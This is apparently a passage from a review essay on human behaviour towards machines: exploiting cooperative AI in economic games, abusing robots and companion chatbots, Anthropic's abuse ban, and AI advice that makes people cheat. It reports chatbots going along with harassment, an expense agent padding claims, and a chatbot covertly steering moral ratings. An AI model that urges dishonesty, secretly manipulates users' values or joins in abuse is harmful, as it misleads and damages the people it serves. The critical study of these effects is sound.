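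Maréchal and colleagues emphasise how people want to look to others, while Giroux and colleagues emphasise how people feel about themselves. These are the two parts of moral cost, and dealing with a machine may reduce both. The machine loses nothing in either case, so indifference to its interests is not enough to explain why people behave worse.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which reports the best-known experiments on exploiting machines, tested whether people cooperate less with AI because they expect it to be selfish. It covers nine experiments with five games. In the trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was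 worth two cents, so the second player earned an extra 60 cents if she betrayed her partner's trust.

Among second players, 75 percent repaid a human partner's trust, but only 34 percent repaid an AI's. Before choosing, 79 percent had predicted that a human partner would cooperate and 83 percent that an AI would, so most had not expected the AI to be selfish. When they chose, they also knew that their partner had already trusted them, so fear of being cheated could not have influenced them.

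The gap was smaller when both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 percent cooperated with a human and 36 percent with an AI. In Chicken, a similar game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, the figures were 69 and 56 percent. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, both results would narrowly miss statistical significance, while the trust game result would still be clearly significant.

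People might also have wanted to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. Cooperation rates in this game hardly differed, at 86 percent with humans and 80 percent with AI. People treated the machine worse when they could profit from it, but had little interest in giving up money to beat it.

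The last experiment used a game in which the partner took a risk that could only benefit the participant. When the partner was human, 43 percent of participants returned the kindness, compared with 22 percent when the partner was an AI. Fewer participants exploited a person than exploited the AI, so those who did were presumably among the less scrupulous, but they reported feeling significantly guiltier than those who exploited the AI.

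These games lasted minutes, and most involved a single decision. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. In the one-shot games, people cooperated with the agent as readily as with a person, unlike Karpus and colleagues' participants. In the repeated games, they cooperated with it less. They were also more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate, even though it was playing for a human.

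Repetition may have revealed a difference that doesn't show in a single choice, but it also adds a strategic motive. Someone who defects against a person in round three has to worry about an offended partner in round four. She may think software doesn't take offence and decide she can safely exploit it more often. She could do this without changing her view of whether exploitation is wrong.

Talking to a machine may help people cooperate with it, at least for a while. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people exchanged messages with a chatbot running GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas. At first they cooperated about as much as pairs of humans had in an earlier experiment, but other differences between the two experiments could have hidden or created a gap in cooperation.

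#### The pooled evidence and a group in which the label made no difference

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 results from 146 studies that compared artificial and human partners who performed equally well. People behaved less generously and helpfully towards artificial partners, a medium-to-large difference. They also showed less moral engagement (moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt), a small-to-medium difference. Both differences were fairly consistent across studies. People trusted artificial partners about as much as human ones, and their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly.

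The result for economic games does not necessarily contradict Karpus and colleagues, whose participants treated humans and AI alike when cooperation served their own interests, as in the Stag Hunt or for the first player in the trust game. An average over many kinds of game could easily hide a difference that appears only when players gain by betraying their partner. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give artificial agents as much instrumental value as humans but less intrinsic value, meaning that people will rely on a machine as they would on a colleague without feeling that they owe it anything.

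Group settings may weaken even this difference. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three humans and one computer-controlled player, which the instructions labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players chose how much of 100 tokens to keep and how much to put into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.5 and split it equally among the four. Players gave more when the group had given more in the previous round, and the label made no detectable difference. The data ruled out an average effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards did not differ by label either.

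This is good evidence that one AI member doesn't spoil cooperation in a group, but it hardly tests whether people exploit machines. Each token in the common account returns 0.375 tokens to every player. A player who keeps a token therefore denies 0.375 to each of the other three, two of whom are human even in a group with an AI, so she can't hurt the machine without hurting people too. She also sees only the group's total, so she never learns whether the AI contributed a lot or nothing. In the trust game, she knows that the AI trusted her and that it alone will lose if she exploits it.

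### A lower standard, or the same standard applied to fewer things?

The participants who took 100 points from a trusting AI may have kept the same moral standard but applied it more narrowly. Their rule might be "don't take advantage of someone who trusts you", and they might not count the AI as someone. Similarly, a player who empties a shopkeeper's till in a video game still thinks stealing is wrong, but doesn't break that rule because the shopkeeper isn't a real person.

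Alternatively, they may have lowered the standard. They might see the betrayal as a minor wrong, excusable because the partner is only a machine. Both readings predict that people exploit AI more and feel less guilt about it, so the trust game cannot distinguish between them.

Most people doubt that machines have an interest in money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, whether different parties need or desire money. The average rating was 82.6 for humans and 25.8 for machines. If a machine has no use for money, then keeping the money instead of giving it to the machine harms nobody and may even be sensible.

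Researchers can separate the two readings by giving the machine's winnings to a person. If people treat machines worse only because machines have no interests, they should treat a machine as well as a human once they know that a human will get the money. If they hold themselves to a lower standard whenever they face a machine, it should make no difference who gets the money. Von Schenk and colleagues examined 160 earlier studies and found that only nine had paid the machine's earnings to a person, while 132 had not told participants where the earnings went. Most of the literature therefore can't distinguish the two readings.

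Von Schenk and colleagues ran the missing comparison with 899 decision-makers. Each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and one better for their partner. The partner was passive in one version and had moved first in the other.

| Partner, and who receives its money | Choices in the partner's favour |
|---|---|
| A human, who keeps it | 29.9% |
| A machine; another participant receives it | 24.3% |
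| A machine; its programmer receives it | 23.5% |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% |
| A machine, which "earns" it | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody receives it | 9.4% |

When a person received the machine's earnings, the gap between how people treated a human partner and how they treated a machine that kept its own earnings shrank by a little under two thirds. To raise their partner's payment by one pound, people who were earning more than their partner would give up an estimated 53 pence for a human, a little over 30 pence for a machine whose earnings went to a person, and close to nothing for the other machines.

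Most of the difference therefore seems to come from people applying their standards more narrowly. The remaining third is harder to explain, because people took more when a machine stood in between even though a person still lost money. Perhaps some participants didn't believe that the money would reach anyone, or found it easier to ignore a person they dealt with only indirectly. They may not have thought the programmer deserved the money, although they treated an uninvolved participant almost the same. Keeping money in this experiment was ungenerous but didn't require lying or breaking a promise, and people may respond differently when the choice is to cheat.

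The experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues is stronger evidence against narrower application, because participants kept exploiting the agent in the repeated games even though it represented a human. Karpus and colleagues had found something similar in the trust game, where participants who were told that the AI earned money for an institution still exploited it. But an institution is a vaguer victim than a person, and Karpus and colleagues say that the case where a particular human benefits needs further study.

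A comparison between countries supports the view that people who exploit machines apply their moral standards more narrowly. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Second players in the trust game repaid a human's trust at similar rates, 66 percent in Japan and 75 percent in the United States. They repaid an AI's trust 56 percent of the time in Japan but only 34 percent in the United States. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Americans who did so rated theirs at 0.7. The Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines. Still, the two groups treated people similarly and machines very differently, which is hard to explain if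 exploiting machines reflects weaker morals in general.

People's willingness to trust bots may also depend on what they believe others approve of. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (2023) quotes researchers who found that they could extend people's "circle of trust" to bots by telling them that others increasingly approve of cooperating with bots. If so, an employer who wants staff to treat a supplier's agent fairly might do better to tell them that their colleagues do so than to give the agent a human face.

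#### Not wanting to know who loses

People don't always decide honestly who their moral standards apply to. When von Schenk and colleagues gave participants no information about the machine's earnings, 42 percent said after playing that nobody received the money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no money to divide, and only 18 percent believed that nobody received it. They were also more likely to think that the experimenter kept the money, at 21 percent compared with 4 percent of the players.

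The players seem to have adopted the belief that made their selfishness harmless. In Bandura's terms, they disengaged by playing down the damage. This makes the two readings harder to tell apart, because a person can nominally keep her standard but avoid applying it by never asking who is behind the machine. Outside the laboratory, there usually is someone behind it. For example, the employee who avoids a cancellation fee by falsely telling a hotel's AI booking agent that she is ill takes that money from the hotel.

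The Zurich coin tosses don't fit either reading well. The researchers paid for every lie, so students had no reason to think that the machine made the lie victimless. Nobody asked the students whether they considered lying to a form less wrong, so the results don't show that they did. A simpler explanation is that they kept the same standard but felt less pressure to live up to it when no person heard the lie.

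#### What each explanation predicts about people

Suppose the employee spends eight months exploiting the agents of hotels and suppliers. If she has only applied her standard more narrowly, she should treat people as well as before and condemn others who mistreat people just as firmly. More practice with machines shouldn't change this. She should even become fairer to an agent once she learns that a particular shopkeeper bears its losses. Her mistakes would come from misidentifying the other party, such as taking a person in a chat window for a bot. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell whether they face a human or an AI might start to treat other humans more exploitatively.

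If she cheats because no person is listening, she would probably stay honest on the phone and in meetings but cheat people she reaches through forms and automated systems, even when she knows they will lose money. The company could largely reverse this by bringing back the clerk, and the number of months she had spent with the machine should not matter.

A lower moral standard should affect more of her behavior. She would take advantage of a trusting colleague more readily than she did in January, even face to face, and would object less when someone else did so. The change should grow with the number of machines she has exploited and persist after she stops dealing with them.

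## Cruelty towards robots and chatbots

People who kick a delivery robot or insult a chatbot usually gain nothing by it, unlike the participants who kept a trusting AI's money, so greed can't explain their behavior. Suppose the employee's expense agent misreads the same receipt for the third time, and she types a paragraph of abuse that she would never send to a colleague. Would eight months of this make her more likely to write to a colleague that way?

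### What people do to machines

*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes an early experiment modelled on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's, with a robot in place of the human victim. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks for his mistakes in a word test, but the man was an actor and felt nothing. In the robot version, twenty students and staff at the Technical University of Eindhoven taught the robot word combinations and gave it a shock for each mistake, adding 15 volts every time. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and its loudspeaker played lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

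All 20 participants went on to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with only 40 percent in the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied. But they took that figure from Milgram's published results instead of running a human comparison themselves, so the two groups may have differed in much besides the victim they were given. The participants felt sorry for the robot, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people will do to a machine under orders than of what they want to do to it. Some people do hold back with an artificial victim, even under orders. In a similar study by Mel Slater that Bartneck and Hu mention, 6 of the 23 people who could see the virtual character they were shocking stopped early.

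In Bartneck and Hu's second experiment, 25 design students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a torch. The researchers had adjusted some of the robots to follow the light badly. A computer then told every student that their robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter gave them a hammer and told them to "kill" the robot so that it couldn't pass on its genes. Students hit the "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones.

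The extra blows are hard to interpret, because a single hard blow can do more damage than several taps, and a student who pitied the robot might have struck hard once to get it over with. The amount of damage did not differ detectably between the two kinds of robot. A camera fault also lost the sound from two thirds of the sessions, so the researchers couldn't measure how long people hesitated. Several students objected, one calling the task inhumane, and almost everyone in the surviving recordings giggled, as some of Milgram's participants had. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) acknowledge in *The morality of abusing a robot* that an experiment like this may measure obedience rather than abuse.

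Outside the laboratory, people abuse robots without being told to. Bartneck and Keijsers report that people blocked and kicked Robovie, a humanoid robot that operated in shopping malls, schools and train stations. Vandals in Philadelphia destroyed a hitchhiking robot, and a drunk man attacked a security robot in a Californian car park. *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* (Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott, 2019) describes a study in which some children insulted, kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents weren't there. The timing suggests that the children knew an adult would disapprove, so they may have abused the robot because they were unsupervised, not because they believed it was fine.

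These cases show that unprompted cruelty happens, but not how common it is, because nobody reports on the shoppers who leave the robots alone. Coghlan and colleagues also mention that participants told to "torture" a toy dinosaur robot called Pleo often refused.

#### Abuse in companion chats

People can abuse chatbots only verbally, but they can do it in private and for as long as they like. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An automatic filter found extreme harassment, violence, sexual content or talk of self-harm in 27 percent of the conversations. Ordinary conversations are probably much milder, since people tend to post the ones that are shocking or funny.

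Chu and colleagues conclude that users "overwhelmingly initiate" the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less one-sided. They recorded the turn in which each side's language first became extreme. For harassment, the first turn had more cases from users (827) than from chatbots (679), but chatbots had more in each of the next three turns and more over all four (2,339 to 1,947). For sexual content, the counts for the two sides were almost equal. The screenshots also can't show who started an exchange, because they contain five or six messages on average and begin wherever the user chose, so the first provocation may have come earlier.

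The chatbots usually went along with extreme messages that were sexual or violent, and they went along with extreme harassment about 45 percent of the time. They politely refused or deflected in fewer than 10 percent of these cases. The percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the replies and agreed with human annotators only 61 percent of the time. Like the expense agent that will pad any claim, these chatbots didn't offer the resistance of a human partner, who would often have answered back or left.

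The forums didn't supply it either. Humour was the most prominent theme in the comments on harmful exchanges, and many users treated the exchanges as entertainment. Chu and colleagues worry that this normalises abuse and that the habits could spread to relationships between people. Their data can't test whether the habits spread, because the screenshots don't show how users treat other people. The chatbots are also three or four years old, and current ones may reply differently.

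### How people judge cruelty to a machine

Someone can be cruel to a robot and still think cruelty to robots is wrong. To find out whether people condemn it as much as cruelty to a person, researchers need to show the same act done to a robot and to a person, which is difficult to film. Bartneck and Keijsers got the footage from Corridor Digital, a company that had made a spoof video of engineers tormenting a humanoid robot. The company had filmed an actor as the victim and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so every scene existed in two versions.

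The researchers cut each version into 14 clips of abuse, from insults to a shooting, and two clips in which the victim fights back. They recruited 166 people online and assigned each to one version. Excluding those who knew the video or found it unrealistic left 127. Participants rated each act from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). Abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was well within the range of chance, and given the data, a true gap much larger than a third of a point is unlikely.

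This result contrasts strikingly with the behaviour of the 20 people who shocked a robot to the limit, but two things weaken it. Viewers gave up nothing by condemning a video, and many may have doubted that the human's suffering was real. Of the 34 people excluded for finding the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version. If some of the remaining viewers also suspected that the man was an actor, they would have judged the attacks on him too leniently, and the result would understate the difference in how people judge cruelty to the two victims.

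Participants did judge the human and the robot differently when the victim fought back. They rated the human's response 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot's 2.99, or "frowned upon", because they saw the robot's identical blows as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may grant robots protection from harm but not a right to defend themselves, much as many people do with animals.

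They also take this difference as a sign that viewers condemned the earlier abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike. They argue that viewers who simply disapproved of abuse, whoever the victim was, should have given both versions of the fighting back similar ratings too. But the attackers in the first 14 clips were human in both versions, while the attacker in the last two was sometimes a robot. Viewers could have disapproved of human bullies regardless of the victim and also found a violent robot frightening.

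#### Does it matter what the robot looks like?

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, and in the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid one. Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). Software that read viewers' facial expressions through a webcam detected the most anger at the treatment of the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the eeriest.

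A more human shape may well increase people's concern, but the robots in the videos were also treated differently. Several viewers thought the leg-breaking was a test of whether the spider could still walk, while few people would see taunting as a test. To isolate the effect of shape, the researchers would have had to film all three robots being treated the same way.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, examined whether people's moral outlook changes their reaction. The sample figures match the earlier paper's exactly, so these are probably the same 201 viewers. The researchers scored how much each person valued care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity, and split the sample in half by that score. The two halves did not differ significantly in anger, but the half that valued care and fairness more was more willing to be physically near the robot.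 The two halves also gave different reasons in their written answers.

When writing about the spider robot, both halves of the viewers mostly said that a robot is property and needs no special protection. For the more humanlike robots, the half that gave more weight to loyalty and authority tended to criticise the attackers' decency, and roughly 40 percent of that half supported some legal protection. The other half condemned the violence more strongly but often supported legal protection only if robots became sentient. So viewers with different values could be equally angry about the same kick for different reasons. A survey that measured only anger would not capture those reasons, which might matter if viewers were later told that the robot felt nothing.

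#### Who speaks up for a robot

People can also show their moral standards by intervening when someone mistreats a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes a 2020 experiment at Yale in which a participant built structures from blocks with three small Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as another participant. One robot kept making mistakes. The researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and finally threw it across the table. After each attack, the robot displayed a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. In one condition, the other two robots did nothing. In the other, they turned towards the mistreated robot and played sad animations, and the researcher remarked that they "looked sad for him".

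Participants intervened more often when the bystander robots looked sad, for instance by telling the researcher to stop. Yet they did not report more empathy for the victim or see its treatment as more abusive. The Yale team suggests that the sad robots may have turned the group against the attacker, or that the indifferent robots made doing nothing seem normal. The researcher may also have contributed to the effect by remarking on the robots' sadness.

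Six of the participants who stayed silent said they saw no need to step in, because the robots had no feelings or wouldn't break. Five felt too shy, scared or uncomfortable to confront the researcher, and two worried about disrupting the task. So fewer than half of this group kept quiet because they saw nothing to object to. Similarly, if the employee says nothing when a colleague screams at a chatbot, she may disapprove as much as she ever did.

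### Does cruelty to machines make people crueller?

Some of the viewers in the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues linked cruelty to robots with how a person treats people. One wrote that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly would probably want to treat people poorly too. Another wrote that someone who mistreats a humanoid robot may eventually mistreat an animal or a person. Only the second viewer claims that the cruelty changes the person. The first treats it as a sign of the person's existing character, which could be accurate even if kicking robots never changed anyone.

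The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the second kind of claim about animals. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Coghlan and colleagues, that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant objected to cruelty because of what it does to the person who commits it, not because he thought people owe animals anything directly, so his argument is easy to apply to things that can't suffer. Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies how people relate to robots, has extended it to social robots, which are built to interact with people as companions or helpers. She suggests that the law might one day protect these robots for the same reason it protects animals.

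The argument applied to robots is that a robot that struggles, cries out or pleads arouses some of the pity that a living creature would, and a person who goes on hurting it has to override that pity. If she does this often enough, on this view, her pity weakens in general and she becomes harder towards people as well.

The most obvious objection is that a person who mistreats a robot knows it can't suffer. Coghlan and colleagues illustrate this with Janet, an artificial character in the comedy series *The Good Place*, who begs for her life and then reminds everyone that she can't feel or die. If the objection is right, pity for Janet is a mistake, and a person who overrides it is thinking clearly. Coghlan and colleagues reply that the link between cruelty to robots and character need not depend on believing that the robot has feelings. The evidence mostly supports them on this point. One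 viewer of the spider video admitted feeling bad for the spider "irrationally", and several of the students with hammers were distressed about a toy they had known for three minutes.

But how much pity people feel for machines varies a good deal, and the argument only applies when they feel some and override it. Someone who curses at an expense agent as she might curse at a jammed printer isn't hardening herself against anything. If the argument is right, tormenting a companion chatbot should do more harm to a user who is fond of it than to one who regards it as a tool. Cruelty to lifelike machines should also harm users more than cruelty to plain ones, which an experiment could check.

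Critics can also question the analogy between robots and animals. A dog's pain is a good reason to stop hurting it, so someone who learns to ignore it has learned to disregard something that matters just as much in people. A robot's cry only imitates pain, so ignoring it might teach a person nothing worse than to tell real suffering from fake, as an actor does when he pretends to strangle his wife on stage every evening. People would then be keeping their moral standard but applying it more narrowly, which could also explain much of the selfishness towards machines in money games.

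A defender of the argument can answer that people recognise each other's suffering by the same signs that machines imitate, such as a pained face or a plea to stop. If the reaction to these signs is partly automatic, someone who gets used to suppressing it with machines might also suppress it with people, even if she believes that only people suffer. If the habit depends on her beliefs instead, she can be cruel to a machine and remain gentle with people. Much of the disagreement is about how such habits form, which philosophy alone can't settle.

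Violent video games offer a partial test, because players attack lifelike characters for years while knowing that nobody is hurt. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this makes players more aggressive. Coghlan and colleagues note that there is no conclusive evidence that enjoying violent films and games leads to violence towards others. If fake cruelty reliably made people much crueller, the effect would probably be hard to dispute by now, but a small effect, or one limited to a few vulnerable people, could remain in dispute for a long time.

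Games are also an imperfect comparison, because they usually reward the player for killing, and she may be thinking about winning rather than about her victim. Someone who torments a companion chatbot has chosen the cruelty herself, writes it in her own words and gets an answer to each message, which seems closer to abusing a person. But the abuse might also release anger that she would otherwise take out on someone else. Bartneck and Hu mention that people often attack machines for this reason, but don't test whether it helps.

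#### Testing for an effect on people

None of the experiments and observations described above measured how participants treated other people afterwards. Bartneck and Hu ended their hammer experiment with a questionnaire and a debriefing in which nobody reported serious concerns. Participants in the video studies only watched abuse, and in the Yale experiment the researcher committed it. The nearest evidence on carry-over to people comes from studies of dehumanisation and of companion chatbots.

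Bartneck and Keijsers explain why robot abuse is hard to study directly. Ethics boards may reject experiments that require people to be abusive, and participants tend to behave well when they know they are being watched. Sophisticated robots are expensive to break, and cheap ones may not arouse much feeling. Researchers therefore use milder substitutes, such as withholding a reward. As in the money games, however, the robot has no use for the reward.

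Chatbots remove some of these obstacles, since insults don't damage them. Researchers could randomly assign people to insult a chatbot that writes as if it were hurt, insult one that replies like a plain machine, or politely correct a chatbot's mistakes. Over several weeks, they could measure how each group treated a clumsy human partner. If overriding pity hardens people, those who insulted the chatbot that seemed hurt should treat the partner worst. If both groups that used insults became equally rude, they might just have got used to rude language. Researchers would also need to check that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, as can easily happen in Milgram's setting.

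### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" in its *Usage Policy*. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced this rule on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. The rule comes at the end of a list that mostly concerns harm to people, such as bullying and the promotion of suicide.

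*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and that it exempts common frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. The rule would allow the employee's outburst about the receipt. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation. This gives abusive users some of the resistance that the companion chatbots on Reddit rarely gave, though it could also send them to a chatbot that allows more abuse.

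The clause gives no reason for the ban and mentions no effect on users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) links the ban to Anthropic's work on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Such interests would be a reason to protect the model for its own sake, whereas Kant's argument would protect it for the sake of the user and the people around her.

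Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that models have such interests. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, he argues that AIs do not feel or suffer. He also warns that a system trained to think it may be conscious, and may have rights, could be impossible to control. After the ban, he said that giving Claude's welfare a place in its training could weaken human control, and that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). His objection is about how such training affects the model and does not address how cruelty affects the user.

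Someone could agree with Suleyman that Claude feels nothing and still support a ban on cruelty to it, if there were good evidence that the cruelty made users harsher towards people. Such a ban would probably have different exemptions from Anthropic's. Anthropic exempts model testing, which makes sense if the aim is to spare the models pointless abuse, because testing serves a purpose. But testers who threaten and insult a model every working day get more practice at cruelty than almost anyone, and if practice makes people cruel, having a good purpose may not protect them.

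## Machines as moral advisers and examples

In the experiments on delegating, exploiting and abusing, people brought the bad intention themselves, but a machine can also supply it. The employee's expense agent could suggest a client dinner before she has thought of one, tell her afterwards that 90 euros is nothing to feel bad about, or pad claims in front of her every week without expressing an opinion. An amoral agent that doesn't try to persuade anyone only does the last of these, which researchers have studied much less thoroughly than recommendations and excuses.

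### Advice to cheat

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people lie more when a machine recommends it. First, 367 people wrote advice for someone about to roll a die and report the result. Some advisers could earn £3 if their reader reported the true roll, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on the two sets of texts to produce both kinds of advice. They kept 20 coherent texts of each kind from people and 20 from the model. In the main experiment, 1,817 people read one of these texts or none, rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each spot they reported was worth 50 pence, but only one participant in ten received this money.

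The table shows the results for people who got no advice and for people who got advice without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| Dishonest, written by AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Dishonest, written by a person | 4.58 | 39% |
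| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 17% |

People without advice took about 19 percent of the money they could have gained by lying, a little less than the average in the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled. People who read the AI's case for lying took about 44 percent.

The human advisers did no better or worse than the machine. Participants who had to guess the source of their advice were right half the time, no better than chance. Telling people the source didn't help either. Those who knew that an AI had written their dishonest advice reported an average of 4.61. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it probably won't stop people from following their bad advice.

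Advice to be honest made no detectable difference to how people reported their die rolls. The estimate is imprecise enough that the AI's appeals could have removed about half of the exaggeration without the experiment detecting it. Still, the result fits the large replication in which recalling the Ten Commandments didn't make people more honest. Most people already know they shouldn't lie about a die roll, so a reminder adds little, whereas an argument for lying may give them an excuse they didn't have.

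Participants' later ratings fit this explanation. On scales from 0 to 100, people who had read dishonest advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 compared with 28), more appropriate (34 compared with 26) and more common (76 compared with 67) than people who had read honest advice did. But, like the dial users, they gave these ratings after choosing, so some may be excuses. They took most of the responsibility themselves, averaging 28 on a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's), and blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one.

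Participants may also have reasoned that researchers who hand out a text in favour of lying don't mind if people lie, much as people may have taken the "maximize profit" label on the dial as permission. If so, the advice changed what they thought this experiment allowed without changing what they thought of lying. A later task with different researchers would help show whether their view of lying had changed, but the experiment ended after about eight minutes.

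AI advice also sways people on moral questions where they have no money at stake. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on moral dilemmas, some about sacrificing lives and some from everyday life. Advice from an AI and from a human had comparable effects. People often changed their minds when the advice went against a choice they had already made. When two pieces of advice conflicted, the content and apparent helpfulness of the advice mattered more than its source.

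### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

GPT-J's readers saw a single paragraph, whereas a chatbot can answer people's objections. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor work, and in another, a teacher hit a pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating without revealing its aim. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

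The chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people contributed to those figures because many had rated nothing below 5. The averages for the other four acts changed little, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38.

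This evidence that a machine can lower a moral standard, and that the change lasts, is weaker than it looks. The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway (an effect called regression to the mean). Suppose a participant's settled view of the manager is a 6, but she gives him a 7 because her own boss annoyed her that morning. Two weeks later she has forgotten the annoyance and gives him a 6. Because the chatbot argued for leniency only when the first rating was high, its cases included a disproportionate number of these overshoots, and the later return to a 6 would look like the chatbot's effect. The comparison ratings began near the middle, so any drift down from the high ones and up from the low ones would mostly have cancelled out.

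One of the paper's main measures has the same flaw. For the acts the chatbot discussed, the index counted any change in the chatbot's direction as positive, but for the comparison acts it counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. A drop from 8 to 6 therefore scored +0.25 after the chatbot had argued for a lower rating and -0.25 after a chat about pets.

To account for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the comparison acts by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly within the session, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did. Over the next two weeks, the high comparison ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, but the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted and that drift doesn't explain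 it.

Their reply is convincing for the immediate change, although people asked again after five minutes may remember their first rating, which leaves little room for drift. But the reply partly undermines their two-week result. If high ratings came down without any persuasion, the gap between the persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed over the fortnight. The paper doesn't report the important test, which is whether the ratings the chatbot targeted fell further from start to finish than comparison ratings that began equally high.

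Another difference is that nobody discussed the four comparison acts. Five minutes of talking about why a manager might promote his niece could soften a harsh rating even if the chatbot took no side, so a chatbot that discussed the act neutrally would have been a better comparison.

#### The effect sizes

The paper also reports that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. This claim rests on Cohen's d, which divides a change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the numbers vary. For the shift towards leniency, the reported d rose from 0.826 to 1.052. But the d values don't fit the paper's own significance tests. For strictness after two weeks, the paper gives a d of 2.269 with 26 people. A change that large and consistent would produce a t-statistic of about 2.269 × √26 = 11.6. Chance would produce that less than once in a billion experiments, but the reported p-value is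 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

The printed values appear to be the standard deviations of the changes, and the average change should have been divided by them. If so, the effect on leniency is 0.50 / 0.826 = 0.61 right after the conversation and 0.67 / 1.052 = 0.64 two weeks later, which is medium-sized and didn't grow. The paper's own test also found no significant difference between the two later ratings.

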